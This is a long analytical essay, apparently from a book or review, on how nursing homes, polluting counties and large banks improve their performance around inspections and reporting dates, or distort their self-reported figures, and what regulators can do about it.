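The 20 weeks of higher effort after an inspection seem to be a response to scrutiny, at least in part. Inspectors may return up to three times to check that the home has fixed the problems they found. In daily payroll data, staffing spikes on the day of the last return visit and then drops below its level in the preceding weeks. The home could have raised its effort because the inspection revealed real hazards, but those hazards are unlikely to have all ended on the day of the last visit.

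### Deaths over the inspection cycle

Like effort, patients' survival over the following four weeks is higher just after an inspection, lower in the middle of the cycle and higher again toward the end. Across the weeks of the cycle, one standard deviation more effort is associated with 5.4% fewer deaths. Effort varies by less than a fifth of a standard deviation, so deaths vary by only about 1%, but American nursing homes had more than 1.2 million residents in 2024.

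To check whether extra staff only postpone deaths by a few days, Gandhi and colleagues repeated the analysis for survival over 8, 12, 26 and 52 weeks and found much the same pattern. The difference comes almost entirely from patients in their first 90 days, many of them recovering from a hospital stay. For long-term residents, whose risk of dying in a given month is lower, survival hardly changes over the cycle. In mid-cycle, residents also become slightly less able to feed themselves, get out of bed and use the toilet, but this is weaker evidence than the deaths because staff make those assessments themselves.

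Homes do not appear to admit healthier people when an inspection is near, which would be a more worrying explanation for the changes in survival. Gandhi and colleagues predicted each patient's survival from what was known on arrival, such as age, diagnoses and earlier hospital treatment. If homes were picking healthier patients, predicted survival would rise and fall along with actual survival, but it stays flat, and the researchers can rule out a change of more than 0.02% among all residents.

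Patients might still differ in ways that a nurse might notice at admission but the records don't contain. To deal with this, the researchers compared patients by where they lived, ignoring which home they actually entered. Patients who lived near homes due for inspection soon should have had a slightly better chance, whichever home took them in, and they did for about the first 33 weeks of their stay. Homes can't choose who lives nearby, so patient mix seems an unlikely explanation.

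### Why spreading the risk raises average effort

Gandhi and colleagues plot effort against the weekly chance of an inspection. The curve is concave, rising steeply at first and then flattening. This shape has a useful consequence for regulators.

Suppose that a home adds no nursing hours when an inspection is impossible, six hours a day when the weekly chance is 2%, and nine hours when it is 4%. An inspector who makes about one visit a year has an average weekly chance of 2% to distribute. If she concentrates it, so that the chance is zero for half the weeks and 4% for the other half, the home adds an average of four and a half hours. If she makes it 2% every week, the home adds six. She makes the same number of visits either way. In general, for any concave response f and any two levels of risk p and q,

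f((p + q)/2) ≥ (f(p) + f(q))/2

Nursing homes respond well to a small chance of inspection, probably because the first extra hours of staffing are cheap. A manager can ask a part-time nurse to stay until six, but beyond that the manager has to pay overtime or hire. Each further increase in effort also seems to improve the inspection result less. In the crackdown on people with brown eyes, by contrast, a small chance of being caught deterred almost nobody.

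Part of the flattening may just reflect slowness, since a home can't recruit in a fortnight when the risk rises sharply. Gandhi and colleagues therefore built a model in which a home has one cost for effort and another for changing it quickly, and fitted it to the payroll data and past inspection results. In the fitted model, performance at an inspection depends 75% on effort in the current week, 19% on the week before and 5% on the week before that. A home gets almost no credit for having worked hard a month ago, so it has a strong incentive to delay effort.

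They then used the model to simulate other inspection schedules. The last column shows the regulator's information, which is the share of her uncertainty about a home's quality that inspections remove in an average week.

| Schedule | Lives saved a year, compared with no inspections | Regulator's information |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date, current frequency | 771 | 56.3% |
| Current timing and frequency | 886 | 56.3% |
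| Unpredictable, current frequency | 978 | 54.8% |
| Current timing, 25% more inspections | 1,112 | 58.9% |
| Unpredictable, 25% more inspections | 1,225 | 56.8% |

Making nursing home inspections unpredictable would save 92 more lives a year, a gain of 10%, without any extra visits. Achieving the same gain under the current timing would take 10% more inspections. Unpredictable inspections would yield less information, because some homes would by chance go a long time without a visit. Gandhi and colleagues put this loss at 2.7%, a fall from 56.3 to 54.8.

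That figure makes the loss look smaller than it is. A regulator would get about 47 of the 56 points from a home's long-run record anyway. Recent inspections supply only the other nine or ten, and unpredictable timing would remove about a sixth of those. The change may still be worthwhile. Gandhi and colleagues estimate that a regulator would have to value each percentage point of information at about 62 lives a year to prefer the present system, and better information does little to change which home patients choose.

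These numbers are less certain than they look. In the November 2025 version of their paper, Gandhi and colleagues estimated that inspections save 851 lives a year and that making them unpredictable would save 12.2% more, or about 104 lives. In the May 2026 version, the 95% confidence interval for that gain is 88 to 96 lives, which excludes the earlier estimate. The interval accounts for statistical noise in the fitted model, but not for doubt about whether the model is the right one. It seems reasonable that unpredictable timing would increase the number of lives saved by roughly a tenth, but nobody has tried it in American nursing homes.

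### What changes while the inspectors are there

*Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (Chen and Dillender, 2025) examines staffing around inspections in more than 15,000 nursing homes. On the peak day, usually the day before the inspection ends, a home's staff together work 23.6 more hours than normal, an increase of 5.9%. Nurses' hours rise by 8.0% and nurse assistants' by 3.4%. Dietitians, social workers and administrators also work more. Most of the extra nursing hours come from regular employees working additional shifts. The day after the inspectors leave, hours fall back to normal or slightly below it.

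Homes also admit 9% fewer new patients on the peak day and temporarily discharge 4% more. Nearly all the patients discharged temporarily go to a hospital and return to the same home within two weeks. Both changes improve the ratio of staff to patients. Sending frail people to hospital just to improve that ratio would be wrong, but the numbers are small. An average home admits 0.79 patients a day and temporarily discharges 0.23, so 100 homes under inspection admit about seven fewer people and send about one more to hospital. Admissions may fall simply because managers are too busy to take in new patients.

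Effort motivated by a good inspection score still does good if its results last, as with vaccination. More nursing home residents get flu and pneumonia shots around an inspection, and they stay vaccinated after the inspectors leave. The overall vaccination rate drifts back within two weeks as new residents replace them.

Older data from Oklahoma show a similar pattern. In an unfinished draft, *Gaming of Quality Inspection*, Huang and Hirth (2015) used the daily staffing reports that the state requires and found that nursing home staffing was 6.3% higher on inspection days than on other days. This gap grew from 5.0% in 2007, before the federal government introduced its star ratings, to 7.9% from 2010 to 2012, when a bad inspection had more serious consequences. Most of the growth was on the day shift, when inspectors are more likely to be present. Staffing on ordinary days also rose after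 the ratings were introduced, so homes were not improving only for inspectors.

Huang and Hirth report an average staffing increase of 23.6% in about a fifth of the nursing homes, but they selected these homes because their staffing was unusually high on inspection days, so the average was bound to be large. The sample also covers only the roughly half of Oklahoma's nursing homes that filed their reports electronically.

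### Tip-offs

Staffing in nursing homes rises on the first day of an inspection, and Huang and Hirth conclude from this that homes know the exact date in advance. Newspapers have reported similar suspicions. If so, the inspectorate would need to stop leaks rather than improve its schedule. But the rise could also be a same-day response, since a manager who sees five inspectors in the lobby at nine can have extra nurses on the ward by noon.

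Gandhi and colleagues obtained the actual start dates of inspections through a freedom-of-information request. Staffing was flat in the days before the start and rose sharply once the inspectors arrived. The government publishes the date an inspection ends, and measured from that date, the same increase seems to begin several days early, which could wrongly suggest that homes knew the inspectors were coming. Homes inspected sooner than usual also do slightly worse, by about a tenth of a violation for every ten weeks, whereas there should be no difference if homes knew the date.

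Chen and Dillender are less sure. An official told them that recorded start dates are unreliable, because inspectors sometimes postpone a visit and leave the old date in the file. Chen and Dillender also notice that temporary discharges and vaccinations, which make more sense to do before inspectors come, peak earlier than staffing does, as one would expect if some homes were preparing in advance.

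Nursing homes start to raise their effort months before an inspection, when the agency has usually not set a date. Some homes probably get a warning, but a leaked date can explain only the last few days of the increase. Homes in states with shorter inspection cycles also raise their effort sooner, as we would expect if they were predicting the next visit from the time since the last one.

### Air monitors that run one day in six

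Health care studies always leave some doubt about whether patients, leaks about inspections or the disruption of having inspectors around affected the results. None of these problems arises with air monitors, so Zou's study of particulate pollution is a valuable check on the health care findings.

Counties in the United States must keep fine particles in the air below a national limit. A monitor that runs every day costs about $41,000 a year, and one that runs every sixth day costs about $21,000, so from 2001 to 2013 about 42% of monitors ran every sixth day. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the schedule a year ahead. Weather and traffic don't follow a six-day cycle, and over time the monitoring days fall equally on every day of the week, so the only thing that plausibly changes every sixth day is whether the county is being measured.

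A NASA satellite passes over each site at about 10:30 every morning, whether or not the monitor on the ground is running. It measures how strongly the air scatters and absorbs sunlight, which indicates the amount of particles over an area ten kilometers square. Using 13 years of these readings, Zou found 1.6% less pollution on days when the monitors were on, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. Pollution showed no six-day cycle around monitors that ran every day, and the cycle disappeared at sites where the agency retired a monitor that ran every sixth day.

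The gap varied around the average, depending on a county's recent pollution levels. It was close to zero when they had been well below the limit and exceeded 7% when they had come close to it. The official record is therefore least reliable for counties near the limit, where the regulator most needs it to be accurate.

The county as a whole fails the standard, rather than any one factory, so it is not obvious who would arrange a cleaner day. When a county fails, local governments must impose stricter rules on their factories and can lose federal highway money. Zou studied the public warnings that 346 cities and metropolitan areas use to ask residents to cut pollution on bad days, and found that a warning was 10% more likely on a monitoring day. Industry may have contributed too. Large gaps were more common in places with many makers of wood products, who pollute heavily and often run below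 capacity, so they can presumably choose when to run.

Chen and Dillender find a similar pattern in nursing homes, where staffing rises more during inspections in areas with more registered nurses available, and in homes with poor past ratings and more local competitors. In both sectors, the pattern is strongest where people have a reason to time their effort to inspections and the means to do it.

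At sites that lost their monitors, pollution rose on the former monitoring days without a matching fall on other days. This suggests that factories had not been shifting pollution to the unmonitored days. Monitoring therefore made the air a little cleaner on one day in six, but it also caused the official average to understate the pollution people were breathing.

### Inspections save lives too

Defenders of inspection can also cite these studies. Gandhi and colleagues' figure of 886 lives a year may well be too low, since their simulation counts only the effort that nursing homes make because an inspection is coming. It leaves out any benefit from the repairs inspectors order or from families using the published results to avoid bad homes.

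The model implies that homes would stay at roughly the mid-cycle low all year without inspections, so I would not read the dip as damage done by inspection, either. The loss is the improvement that the same visits would have produced with better timing.

Inspection results also remain informative despite the staffing spike. Chen and Dillender compared patients who lived nearer to a highly rated home with those who lived nearer to a poorly rated one, because distance strongly affects where people go and has little to do with how ill they are. Going to a home with an above-average inspection rating lowered the chance of dying within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points, or about 5%. Good homes still look better than bad ones during an inspection, even though every home looks better than usual. The ratings predicted survival best among homes that raised their staffing least for the visit, so the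 temporary effort makes the ranking somewhat less accurate. That effort is a bigger problem for decisions that depend on a fixed standard, such as whether a home is safe enough to stay open.

Chen and Dillender followed 14 common types of formal citation that inspectors issue. They found that some led to lasting improvements in the cited area, but those with vague criteria and low fines achieved little.

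Evidence on hospital accreditation as a whole is mostly favorable. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, covers 24 studies of patient outcomes, of which 15 found a benefit, five found no benefit, and none found overall harm. Most of the studies that linked accreditation to lower mortality came from two programs, one American and one Danish. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* reports no significant gains and a possible increase in hospital deaths. The increase could reflect accredited hospitals attracting sicker patients, but deaths from heart attacks also rose, which makes that explanation less convincing.

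A randomized trial in Denmark is the best evidence against overstating the importance of surprise. Investigators assigned hospitals to announced or unannounced accreditation visits and, according to a summary by AHRQ, the US agency for health care quality research, found no difference in how well the two groups met the performance indicators. If last-minute preparation had worked, the hospitals that knew the date should have scored higher. Perhaps the indicators depended on routines that take months to build, so that a week of preparation would help little, whereas a nursing home can add nurses to a shift within hours.

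## Bank balance sheets on reporting dates

Large banks can change how they look even faster than nursing homes can, because much of their borrowing lasts only overnight unless both sides renew it. They also know exactly which day regulators will measure them.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and supervisors agree on international standards, called for extra capital at the banks whose failure would do the most damage. Capital is the shareholders' money in a bank, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. The Committee scores each bank on its importance to the world's financial system, and the score determines how much extra capital the bank needs. A bank can lower its score by doing less business, so safety effort here mostly means limiting the business it does.

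### Scores and bands

Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks’ window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, a Basel Committee working paper, explain the scoring. Each bank reports 13 figures, such as its total size, its claims on other countries and the payments it handles. For each figure, the Committee works out the bank's share of the total for about 75 of the world's largest banks. The score is a weighted average of these shares, in hundredths of a percent:

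score = 10,000 × sum of (weight × bank's amount ÷ total for all banks)

A bank that scores 130 or more is a "global systemically important bank" and needs extra capital, which rises in steps.

| Score | Extra capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0% |
| 230–329 | 1.5% |
| 330–429 | 2.0% |
| 430–529 | 2.5% |
| 530–629 | 3.5% |

Risk-weighted assets are the bank's loans and investments, with the riskier ones counted more heavily. A few of the 13 figures cover the whole year, but most show the bank's position on the last day of its financial year, usually December 31.

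One of the snapshots covers derivatives, contracts whose payments depend on something else, such as an interest rate. It records their notional amount, the sum on which the parties calculate the payments. The parties rarely exchange that sum itself, so notional amounts are very large, about €632 trillion worldwide in mid-2022 for privately arranged contracts.

Suppose that a bank has €40 trillion of the €611 trillion of derivatives in the Committee's sample and expects a score of 235. Derivatives have a weight of 6.67%, so they contribute about 44 points. If the bank cuts them to €32 trillion for the last day of the year, they contribute about 35 points and its score falls to 227. This lowers its extra capital requirement from 1.5% to 1% of risk-weighted assets. If those assets are €500 billion, the bank needs €2.5 billion less capital. If it had expected a score of 280, the same cut would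 not have lowered its requirement.

### The year-end drop in derivatives

Banks shrink at year-end, but the scoring rule is only one possible reason. Clients trade less around Christmas, and some bank taxes, stress tests and other capital rules also use year-end figures. To isolate the scoring rule's effect, Naylor and colleagues used the fact that it rewards shrinking mainly for banks near the edge of a band.

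The researchers had confidential quarterly data from 2010 to 2022 on 70 banks, which together held 97% of the world's privately arranged derivatives. Fifteen of the banks usually scored below a threshold but within 40 points of it. The other 55 usually scored above a threshold or further away from one. The extra capital requirement began to take effect in 2016, so they could compare the two groups before and after that. If Christmas or some other rule were responsible, it should have affected both groups in much the same way.

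Before 2016, both groups cut their derivatives by about 5% at year-end, relative to the quarters on either side. Afterward, the 55 banks kept making cuts of about that size, while the 15 banks made increasingly large ones, reaching over 20% in 2019. After allowing for size, type of business, capital and country, Naylor and colleagues estimate that the rule led the 15 banks to cut an extra eight percentage points. These banks held €351 trillion of derivatives, so the extra cut came to roughly €30 trillion a year, which is about 5% of the global total and around half of the year-end drop across all 70 banks. The other banks did not take up the business, so the total fell.

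The published formula for the size of the drop has an oddity. It compares the fourth quarter (Q4) with the third quarter and the first quarter of the next year:

drop = ((Q3 − Q4) + (Q1 − Q4)) ÷ (½ × (Q3 + Q1))

A bank that goes from 100 to 90 and back to 100 has shrunk by 10%, but this formula gives 20%. The formula may only be a misprint. Naylor and colleagues also tried three measures that do not double the drop, which gave an effect of six to eight percentage points, or €21–28 trillion. The headline figure is therefore about right, though perhaps a little high.

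A more serious doubt is that Naylor and colleagues chose the 40-point range after looking at a plot of the same data, which makes a strong result easier to find. Ranges that end at the threshold or just above it give an effect of 8 to 12 percentage points, but the effect disappears when the range runs from 20 points below the threshold to 15 points above. The paper's explanation is that supervisors can overrule a score, so a bank that would normally be just above a threshold expects them to move it back up if it shrinks, and doesn't bother. I find this plausible, but it would be more convincing if the authors had predicted it.

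The gap between the groups was also smaller in 2020 and 2021, at about five percentage points, and was no longer statistically significant. This may be because only seven banks were just below a threshold by 2021.

### Repos, and a comparison between countries

A repo, or repurchase agreement, is a short-term loan in the form of a sale. A bank sells a bond and agrees to buy it back, often the next day, for slightly more. Repos count toward several of the 13 figures, and they fall sharply at year-end too.

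Naylor and colleagues find that the rule increased this drop by 13 percentage points among banks just below a threshold, but the result is only marginally significant, and it loses significance when they look only at the larger banks. In the raw data, the other banks cut their repos more. One likely reason is that repos are easy to cut. If shrinking for a few days costs almost nothing, banks far from a threshold may also do it because of some other rule, so comparing them with banks near one reveals little. The data also have only four readings a year, which is few for loans that often last one night.

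A different rule, the leverage ratio, provides better evidence on repos. It compares a bank's capital with its total exposures, regardless of risk. Banks in the European Union can calculate it from their positions on the last day of the quarter, while some other jurisdictions require an average of daily positions. Naylor and colleagues report that Aldasoro and colleagues used this difference and found that EU banks withdraw from repo markets at quarter-end significantly more than banks elsewhere. Quarter-end falls on the same day for nearly all banks, so the calendar alone can't explain the gap.

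This behavior can create a danger of its own, whereas adding nurses during an inspection week does patients no harm. When several large banks stop lending on the same day, their clients may not find cash elsewhere, and a shock that day would do more damage.

### Effects on scores

The year-end drop also leaves some banks with too little capital. Garcia and colleagues, in a study summarized by Naylor and colleagues, recalculated EU banks' scores using data from the quarters on either side of year-end. They estimate that between 2014 and 2020 up to 13 banks faced lower capital requirements than they otherwise would have, and that three of them avoided being designated as systemically important.

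Torstensson and Welz (2023), in *Policy options for addressing window dressing in the G-SIB framework*, did a similar calculation for 18 European banks. At the eight systemically important banks, official scores were on average seven points lower than scores based on the first three quarters, and the largest difference was 38 points. A seven-point difference matters only to a bank already close to a threshold. But the less important banks' scores were lower by about the same proportion, which suggests that the rule is not the only cause.

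A bank's score depends on its share of the total, so when other banks shrink their balance sheets, the score of a bank that leaves its own unchanged rises. Torstensson and Welz point out that this bank may then shrink its balance sheet too, to keep its score from rising.

### The banks' reply

GFMA, IIF and ISDA, trade associations for banks and derivatives dealers, rejected these findings in their *Consultation response*. They argue that business falls at year-end because investors recall bonds they have lent, governments issue less debt and clients want less risk. They also point to compression, in which banks cancel contracts that offset each other. This reduces the notional amount but leaves market risk much the same. European rules require firms with more than 500 contracts to consider compression twice a year.

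Seasonal demand probably explains much of the drop. Both groups of banks were already shrinking by 5% before the rule, and Naylor and colleagues attribute only about half of the later drop to the rule. But it does not explain why banks just below a threshold began to shrink more than the others once the rule took effect. Compression could explain that change only if those banks had started timing their compression for year-end, which would itself be window-dressing. In that case, the danger may have fallen by much less than the notional amount.

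The associations also doubt that window-dressing is practical. They calculate that a bank would have to cut its derivatives by €916 billion or its total exposures by €51 billion to lower its score by one point, and they call the cut in total exposures unrealistic for a single bank. Their doubt is reasonable for derivatives, since an extra cut of 8% would lower the score of an average bank in the group of 15 by less than two points. But Torstensson and Welz found that 22 European banks together were as much as €1.1 trillion smaller at year-end than in the preceding quarter, an average of €50 billion each, which is almost the same amount that the associations call unrealistic.

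The associations object on practical grounds that daily averages would be expensive. Banks check these figures once a quarter, and checking them daily across subsidiaries in many countries would require new systems and might make the data less reliable. The associations proposed averaging the four quarter-end figures instead.

### Replacing the snapshot with an average

The bank in the example saved about eight points by cutting its derivatives on one day. With an average of four quarter-ends, the same cut would save two points, and with an average of twelve month-ends, about two-thirds of a point. With a daily average, a cut that lasted two weeks would save about a third of a point. The bank could still save all eight points under a quarter-end average by making the cut on four dates a year, or under a month-end average by making it on twelve. With a daily average, it would have to stay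 smaller all year, which is what the regulators want.

The Basel Committee's March 2024 consultation paper, *Global systemically important banks*, proposed averaging and leaned toward daily figures. It suggested a start on January 1, 2027, after a trial year in which banks would report both kinds of figure.

The United States has its own version of the score, which is usually stricter and so determines how much capital American banks need. It mostly multiplies a bank's own figures by fixed numbers instead of comparing them with a world total, so that banks can predict the result, and they seem to use this to their advantage. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), a proposal issued in March, notes that scores tend to cluster just under the top of a band, especially at year-end. It would require the eight most important American banks to report daily averages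 for derivatives, for securities they trade or might sell, and for what they owe other financial firms and are owed by them. The banks would report only monthly averages for figures that are harder to value or to change quickly, such as illiquid assets.

The Federal Reserve would also narrow the bands in the American score, to steps of 0.1 percentage points every 20 points instead of 0.5 every 100. This would not remove the incentive by itself, whereas averaging makes a brief cut nearly worthless. If banks' scores were spread evenly, an eight-point cut would save 0.5 percentage points for eight banks in a hundred under the current bands, and 0.1 for 40 in a hundred under the narrower ones. The average saving across banks is the same, so the narrower bands would give more banks a smaller reason to shrink.

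In June, ISDA, SIFMA and IIF (2026) asked for monthly instead of daily averages of derivatives. Two of these associations had earlier told the Basel Committee that even monthly averages were too burdensome, so they have softened their position. They argue that contracts build up between rounds of compression and that a daily average would count this temporary excess. But if banks compress just before each month-end, monthly figures would always measure their derivatives at the lowest level. The largest banks also disagreed with one another, but over how to count short-term funding, according to Volkova's *Clash of titans* (2026).

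The American surcharge rule was still not final on December 1, 2026, when Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that the Fed expected to finish it shortly but gave no date, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). The Basel Committee had not adopted averaging by June 2026, when ISDA, SIFMA and IIF urged the Fed to wait for the Committee before changing the internationally comparable score.

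### How closely banks time the drop

Daily repo data show how closely banks can time their response to a known date. Torstensson and Welz report that repo volumes in the euro area start to fall six or seven days before year-end, drop by 25%, and take more than ten days to recover. At other quarter-ends, when fewer rules use that day's balance sheet, the fall starts only two or three days ahead and is half as large.

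Naylor and colleagues also describe Bassi and colleagues' study of six systemically important banks. In the last four days of the year, the three banks close to a threshold cut the repos that would appear on their balance sheets but maintained those that would not. The three further away cut neither kind. Six banks are too few to rule out chance, but a general fall in demand would presumably have reduced both kinds of repo. Any safety from the smaller repo books lasted two or three weeks around the reporting date, and the banks were their usual size for the rest of the year.

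## Risk figures supplied by the regulated firm

A bank that shrinks its balance sheet for December 31 is in fact smaller that day, and supervisors can count what it holds. It is harder for them to check figures that only the bank can produce, such as its estimate of how likely a borrower is to default. Since 2007, large banks have been able to use such estimates to calculate how much capital they need. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) uses German loan records to measure how accurate the estimates were once capital requirements depended on them.

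### Fixed weights or the bank's own model

Under the first Basel agreement, in 1988, regulators sorted assets into a few groups, each with a fixed risk weight. The capital that a bank needed for a loan was

capital = 8% × risk weight × loan

An unsecured loan to a company had a risk weight of 100%, so a €10 million loan required €800,000 of capital whether the company was thriving or close to bankruptcy. This gave banks a reason to lend to riskier companies, which pay more interest.

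Basel II, which took effect in 2007, let banks keep the fixed weights or, if supervisors approved, calculate weights with their own statistical models. These models mainly estimate the probability that a borrower will default within a year, and a standard formula turns that into a risk weight. A large company with a default probability of 0.38% gets a weight of 65%, so a €10 million loan to it requires about €520,000 of capital. At 0.54%, the weight is 76% and the capital about €610,000. The weight rises fastest for the safest borrowers, so a bank reduces its required capital most by trimming estimates that are already low.

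### One borrower, two estimates

Of the 1,603 German banks in the study, 45 chose to use models, and those 45 made about half of the loans. Each bank divided its loans into portfolios, and supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, over as long as five years. The banks also estimated default probabilities for the portfolios still awaiting approval, but the fixed weights still determined how much capital those loans required.

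A company might therefore borrow from two of these banks in the same year, and its loan might be in an approved portfolio at one and a waiting portfolio at the other. Under the usual German loan terms, a company that defaults on one loan defaults on all of them, so both banks were estimating the same probability of default. Behn and colleagues found that the estimates in approved portfolios, which determined capital, were 22 to 29% lower than those in waiting portfolios. Correcting a typical estimate for this gap would raise the capital requirement by 12.5 to 17.5%.

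This comes close to the test for effort that follows scrutiny, because the borrower's risk was the same at both banks and only the use of the estimate differed. But supervisors also looked at the estimates for portfolios awaiting approval when they decided whether to approve a model, so a bank had a reason to make those estimates accurate before approval and low afterward.

The averages for all the loans of the 45 banks, from 2008 to 2012, point the same way.

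| | Fixed weights | Bank's own model |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of default within a year | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Loans that defaulted within a year | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| Risk weight under the Basel II formula | 59% | 49% |
| First recorded loss, as a share of the loan | 0.49% | 0.51% |
| Interest rate | 7.9% | 8.8% |

The loans that looked safer on paper defaulted more often. Their first recorded losses were about the same as those on the other loans, but their final losses, after corrections, were 0.64 to 0.78 percentage points higher.

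If the banks had used actual default rates instead of their estimates, they would have needed €34.7 billion (76%) more capital for the unsecured part of these loans. This increase is much larger than 12.5 to 17.5% because it comes from comparing the banks' estimates with actual defaults rather than with another bank's estimate. It also gives full weight to the borrowers that banks rated safest, who had the largest unsecured loans. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks expected 0.06% to default and 0.53% did. That quarter accounts for €24.4 billion of the extra capital.

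Honest mistakes could explain part of the gap, since many of the lowest estimates will be too low by accident. But many of the highest estimates should then be too high by accident, and defaults in that group also exceeded the estimates, by about 20%.

### Signs that the banks knew

A lender normally charges a company less interest when it thinks the company is unlikely to default. Yet the banks charged higher rates on loans in the model-based portfolios, even to the same company in the same year. Supervisors did not see these rates, so a bank had no reason to distort them. The rates therefore suggest that the people who priced the loans knew about risks that were missing from the capital calculation.

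The interest-rate evidence is limited because the German loan register doesn't record rates, and Behn and colleagues could work them out from repayments and company accounts for only about 4% of their observations. Interest rates also reflect more than the chance of default. For example, a bank may charge more for loans that are likely to go bad together in a recession. But if that explained the rates on the model-based loans, those loans should have done better than the others in good years, but they defaulted more in both the downturn and the recovery.

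Banks also underestimated risk most when they had the most to gain from doing so. Banks with little capital to spare gave lower risk estimates for the same company than well-capitalized banks did, and so did banks that depended more on interest income. However, the larger of the 45 banks underestimated risk less.

When a portfolio moved to the new rules, the estimates for existing borrowers did not fall significantly. Supervisors would easily have noticed a sudden drop across a whole portfolio, and a bank could not alter an approved model without permission. Banks had more freedom with new loans. Estimates depend partly on judgment, such as how good the company's managers are, and a bank can leave out bad news about a new borrower without any earlier figure to contradict it. Among the loans that ended up under the model-based rules, those made in the 12 months after the reform had worse estimates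 than those made in the 12 months before. By 2010, the estimates for the later loans had underestimated defaults by about one percentage point more than those for the earlier loans. Loans that stayed under the fixed weights showed no such difference.

### Other explanations, and later limits on the models

Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud, and they consider several more innocent explanations. One is a winner's curse. Suppose three banks honestly estimate a company's default probability at 0.4%, 0.5% and 0.6%. The bank with the lowest estimate needs the least capital, so it can make the cheapest offer and win the loan, and only its estimate enters the records. This probably happens sometimes, but it would lower the interest rates on the model-based loans, and those rates were higher.

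Banks may also have pushed to get their most optimistic models approved first, although that would not explain why the problem came mainly from new loans. The rules may also have been too rigid, so that banks could not correct an approved model as easily as they could change an interest rate. If so, banks with more freedom should have produced better figures. But loans had lower risk weights and higher losses under an advanced version of the rules, in which banks also estimated how much they would lose in a default.

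The reason supervisors missed the problem is less clear. They may have been too close to the banks or had too little data, since they checked one model at a time, whereas the researchers could pool the loans of 45 banks. Behn and colleagues doubt that supervisors deliberately tolerated the problem to encourage lending, because central bankers later complained publicly about how much the models varied.

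In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed to raise the minimum default probability that a bank can use, give more detailed instructions for estimating, and limit how far a bank's models can reduce its required capital below what the fixed weights would require. Once a bank reaches this limit, a lower estimate no longer reduces its required capital. The European Central Bank also began a review of banks' models that year, with more than 200 on-site examinations.

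A minimum default probability would have to be about 0.5% to match actual defaults among the loans that looked safest. More than half of the model-based loans had estimates below that, so they would all get the same weight, much as under the 1988 rules. Despite this drawback, Behn and colleagues favor simpler rules. They doubt that models written by supervisors would solve the problem, because banks would adapt to those too.

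### Falls that nursing homes leave out

Some regulated firms report injuries such as broken hips, which, unlike default probabilities, are not a matter of judgment. American nursing homes must report serious falls and pressure ulcers (bedsores), and regulators use these reports in the homes' star ratings, alongside inspections and staffing.

Sanghavi and Chen (*Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities*, 2023) checked the reports of 13,179 nursing homes against hospital bills from 2011 to 2017. Homes should have recorded every serious fall that sent a resident to hospital, but they recorded 60% of 98,669 such falls. They recorded 68% of 39,894 severe pressure ulcers.

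Nursing homes that reported less than half of their serious falls sent residents to hospital for falls about as often as homes that reported more than 80%, but their published fall rate was lower (2.6% compared with 3.7%). Their average quality rating, which relies largely on self-reported measures, was slightly higher (3.69 stars compared with 3.52), and their average rating from inspectors was slightly lower (2.69 compared with 2.84).

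Careless record-keeping probably explains some of the omissions. A home that wanted to deceive families would presumably leave out both falls and pressure ulcers, but in states where homes reported falls well, they tended to report ulcers badly. Homes that left out the most ulcers also had slightly better inspection ratings than those that reported nearly all of them, which suggests that the omissions aren't simply a case of bad homes hiding their failures.

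The problem continued from July 2022 to June 2023, when nursing homes failed to report 43% of falls with major injury, according to a similar comparison by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG, *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury*, 2025). For-profit homes, chains and larger homes left out falls more often, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nursing homes fail to report 43% of most serious falls*. The Washington Times (2025) describes a five-star home that reported only three of its serious falls and showed a fall rate of 1.3%, below the national average of 3.4%.

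Regulators have already replaced nursing homes' own staffing figures with measures calculated from payroll records, which they began to publish in spring 2018. Using these measures, Williams, Zheng and White (2019) found in *Payroll-Based Staffing Measures for Nursing Homes* that staffing was about 17% lower at weekends and that registered nurses' hours were 38% lower. The old figures, which homes reported around the time of inspections, could easily miss this. Payroll measures can also have gaps. According to *Invisible staffing churn in nursing homes*, the official measure of staff turnover misses a growing short-term workforce.

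### Air monitors that stop on bad days

In September 2013, officials closed two of the three lanes leading from Fort Lee, New Jersey, to the George Washington Bridge as political revenge. During the traffic jams that followed, an air monitor on the roof of a firehouse in nearby Jersey City recorded nothing. The gap in its data lasted 13 days, its longest in a decade. The monitor had stopped three days before the lanes closed, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) blamed an equipment malfunction.

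Mu and colleagues tested whether the same monitor tended to stop when the local authorities expected bad air, without trying to settle what happened that week. The monitor collected data 88% of the time on ordinary days, but only about 59% of the time on days when Jersey City issued a pollution alert and on the day before. When the researchers shuffled the alert dates at random 5,000 times, only 1.4% of the shuffles produced as large a change over the week around an alert.

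States have a reason to skip high-pollution days, because the EPA ignores missing readings and typically lets a monitor miss a quarter of its readings. Suppose a county has 80 days at 8 micrograms of fine particles per cubic meter and ten days at 26. Its average is 10, above the current annual limit of 9. If the monitor is off on the ten bad days, the recorded average is 8 and the county passes.

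Mu and colleagues tested 1,359 monitors and flagged 11.7%, or about 159. Chance alone would flag about 68, so many of the flags may be false positives. The locations of the flagged monitors are stronger evidence than their number. Fourteen metropolitan areas contain 60% of them, including Phoenix, where the test flagged 23 of 86 monitors. Chicago and Philadelphia have many monitors but very few flagged ones. Monitors in the same city share alert dates and often staff, so a single coincidence could flag several. But coincidence would not explain why monitors in counties that were violating federal limits were 64% more likely to be flagged than others in the same state.

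EPA officials suggested to the researchers that local agencies might be taking monitors offline for maintenance so they would be ready for the pollution. That could explain a gap a few days before an alert, but not why the Jersey City monitor was most likely to be off on the day before an alert and the day of the alert.

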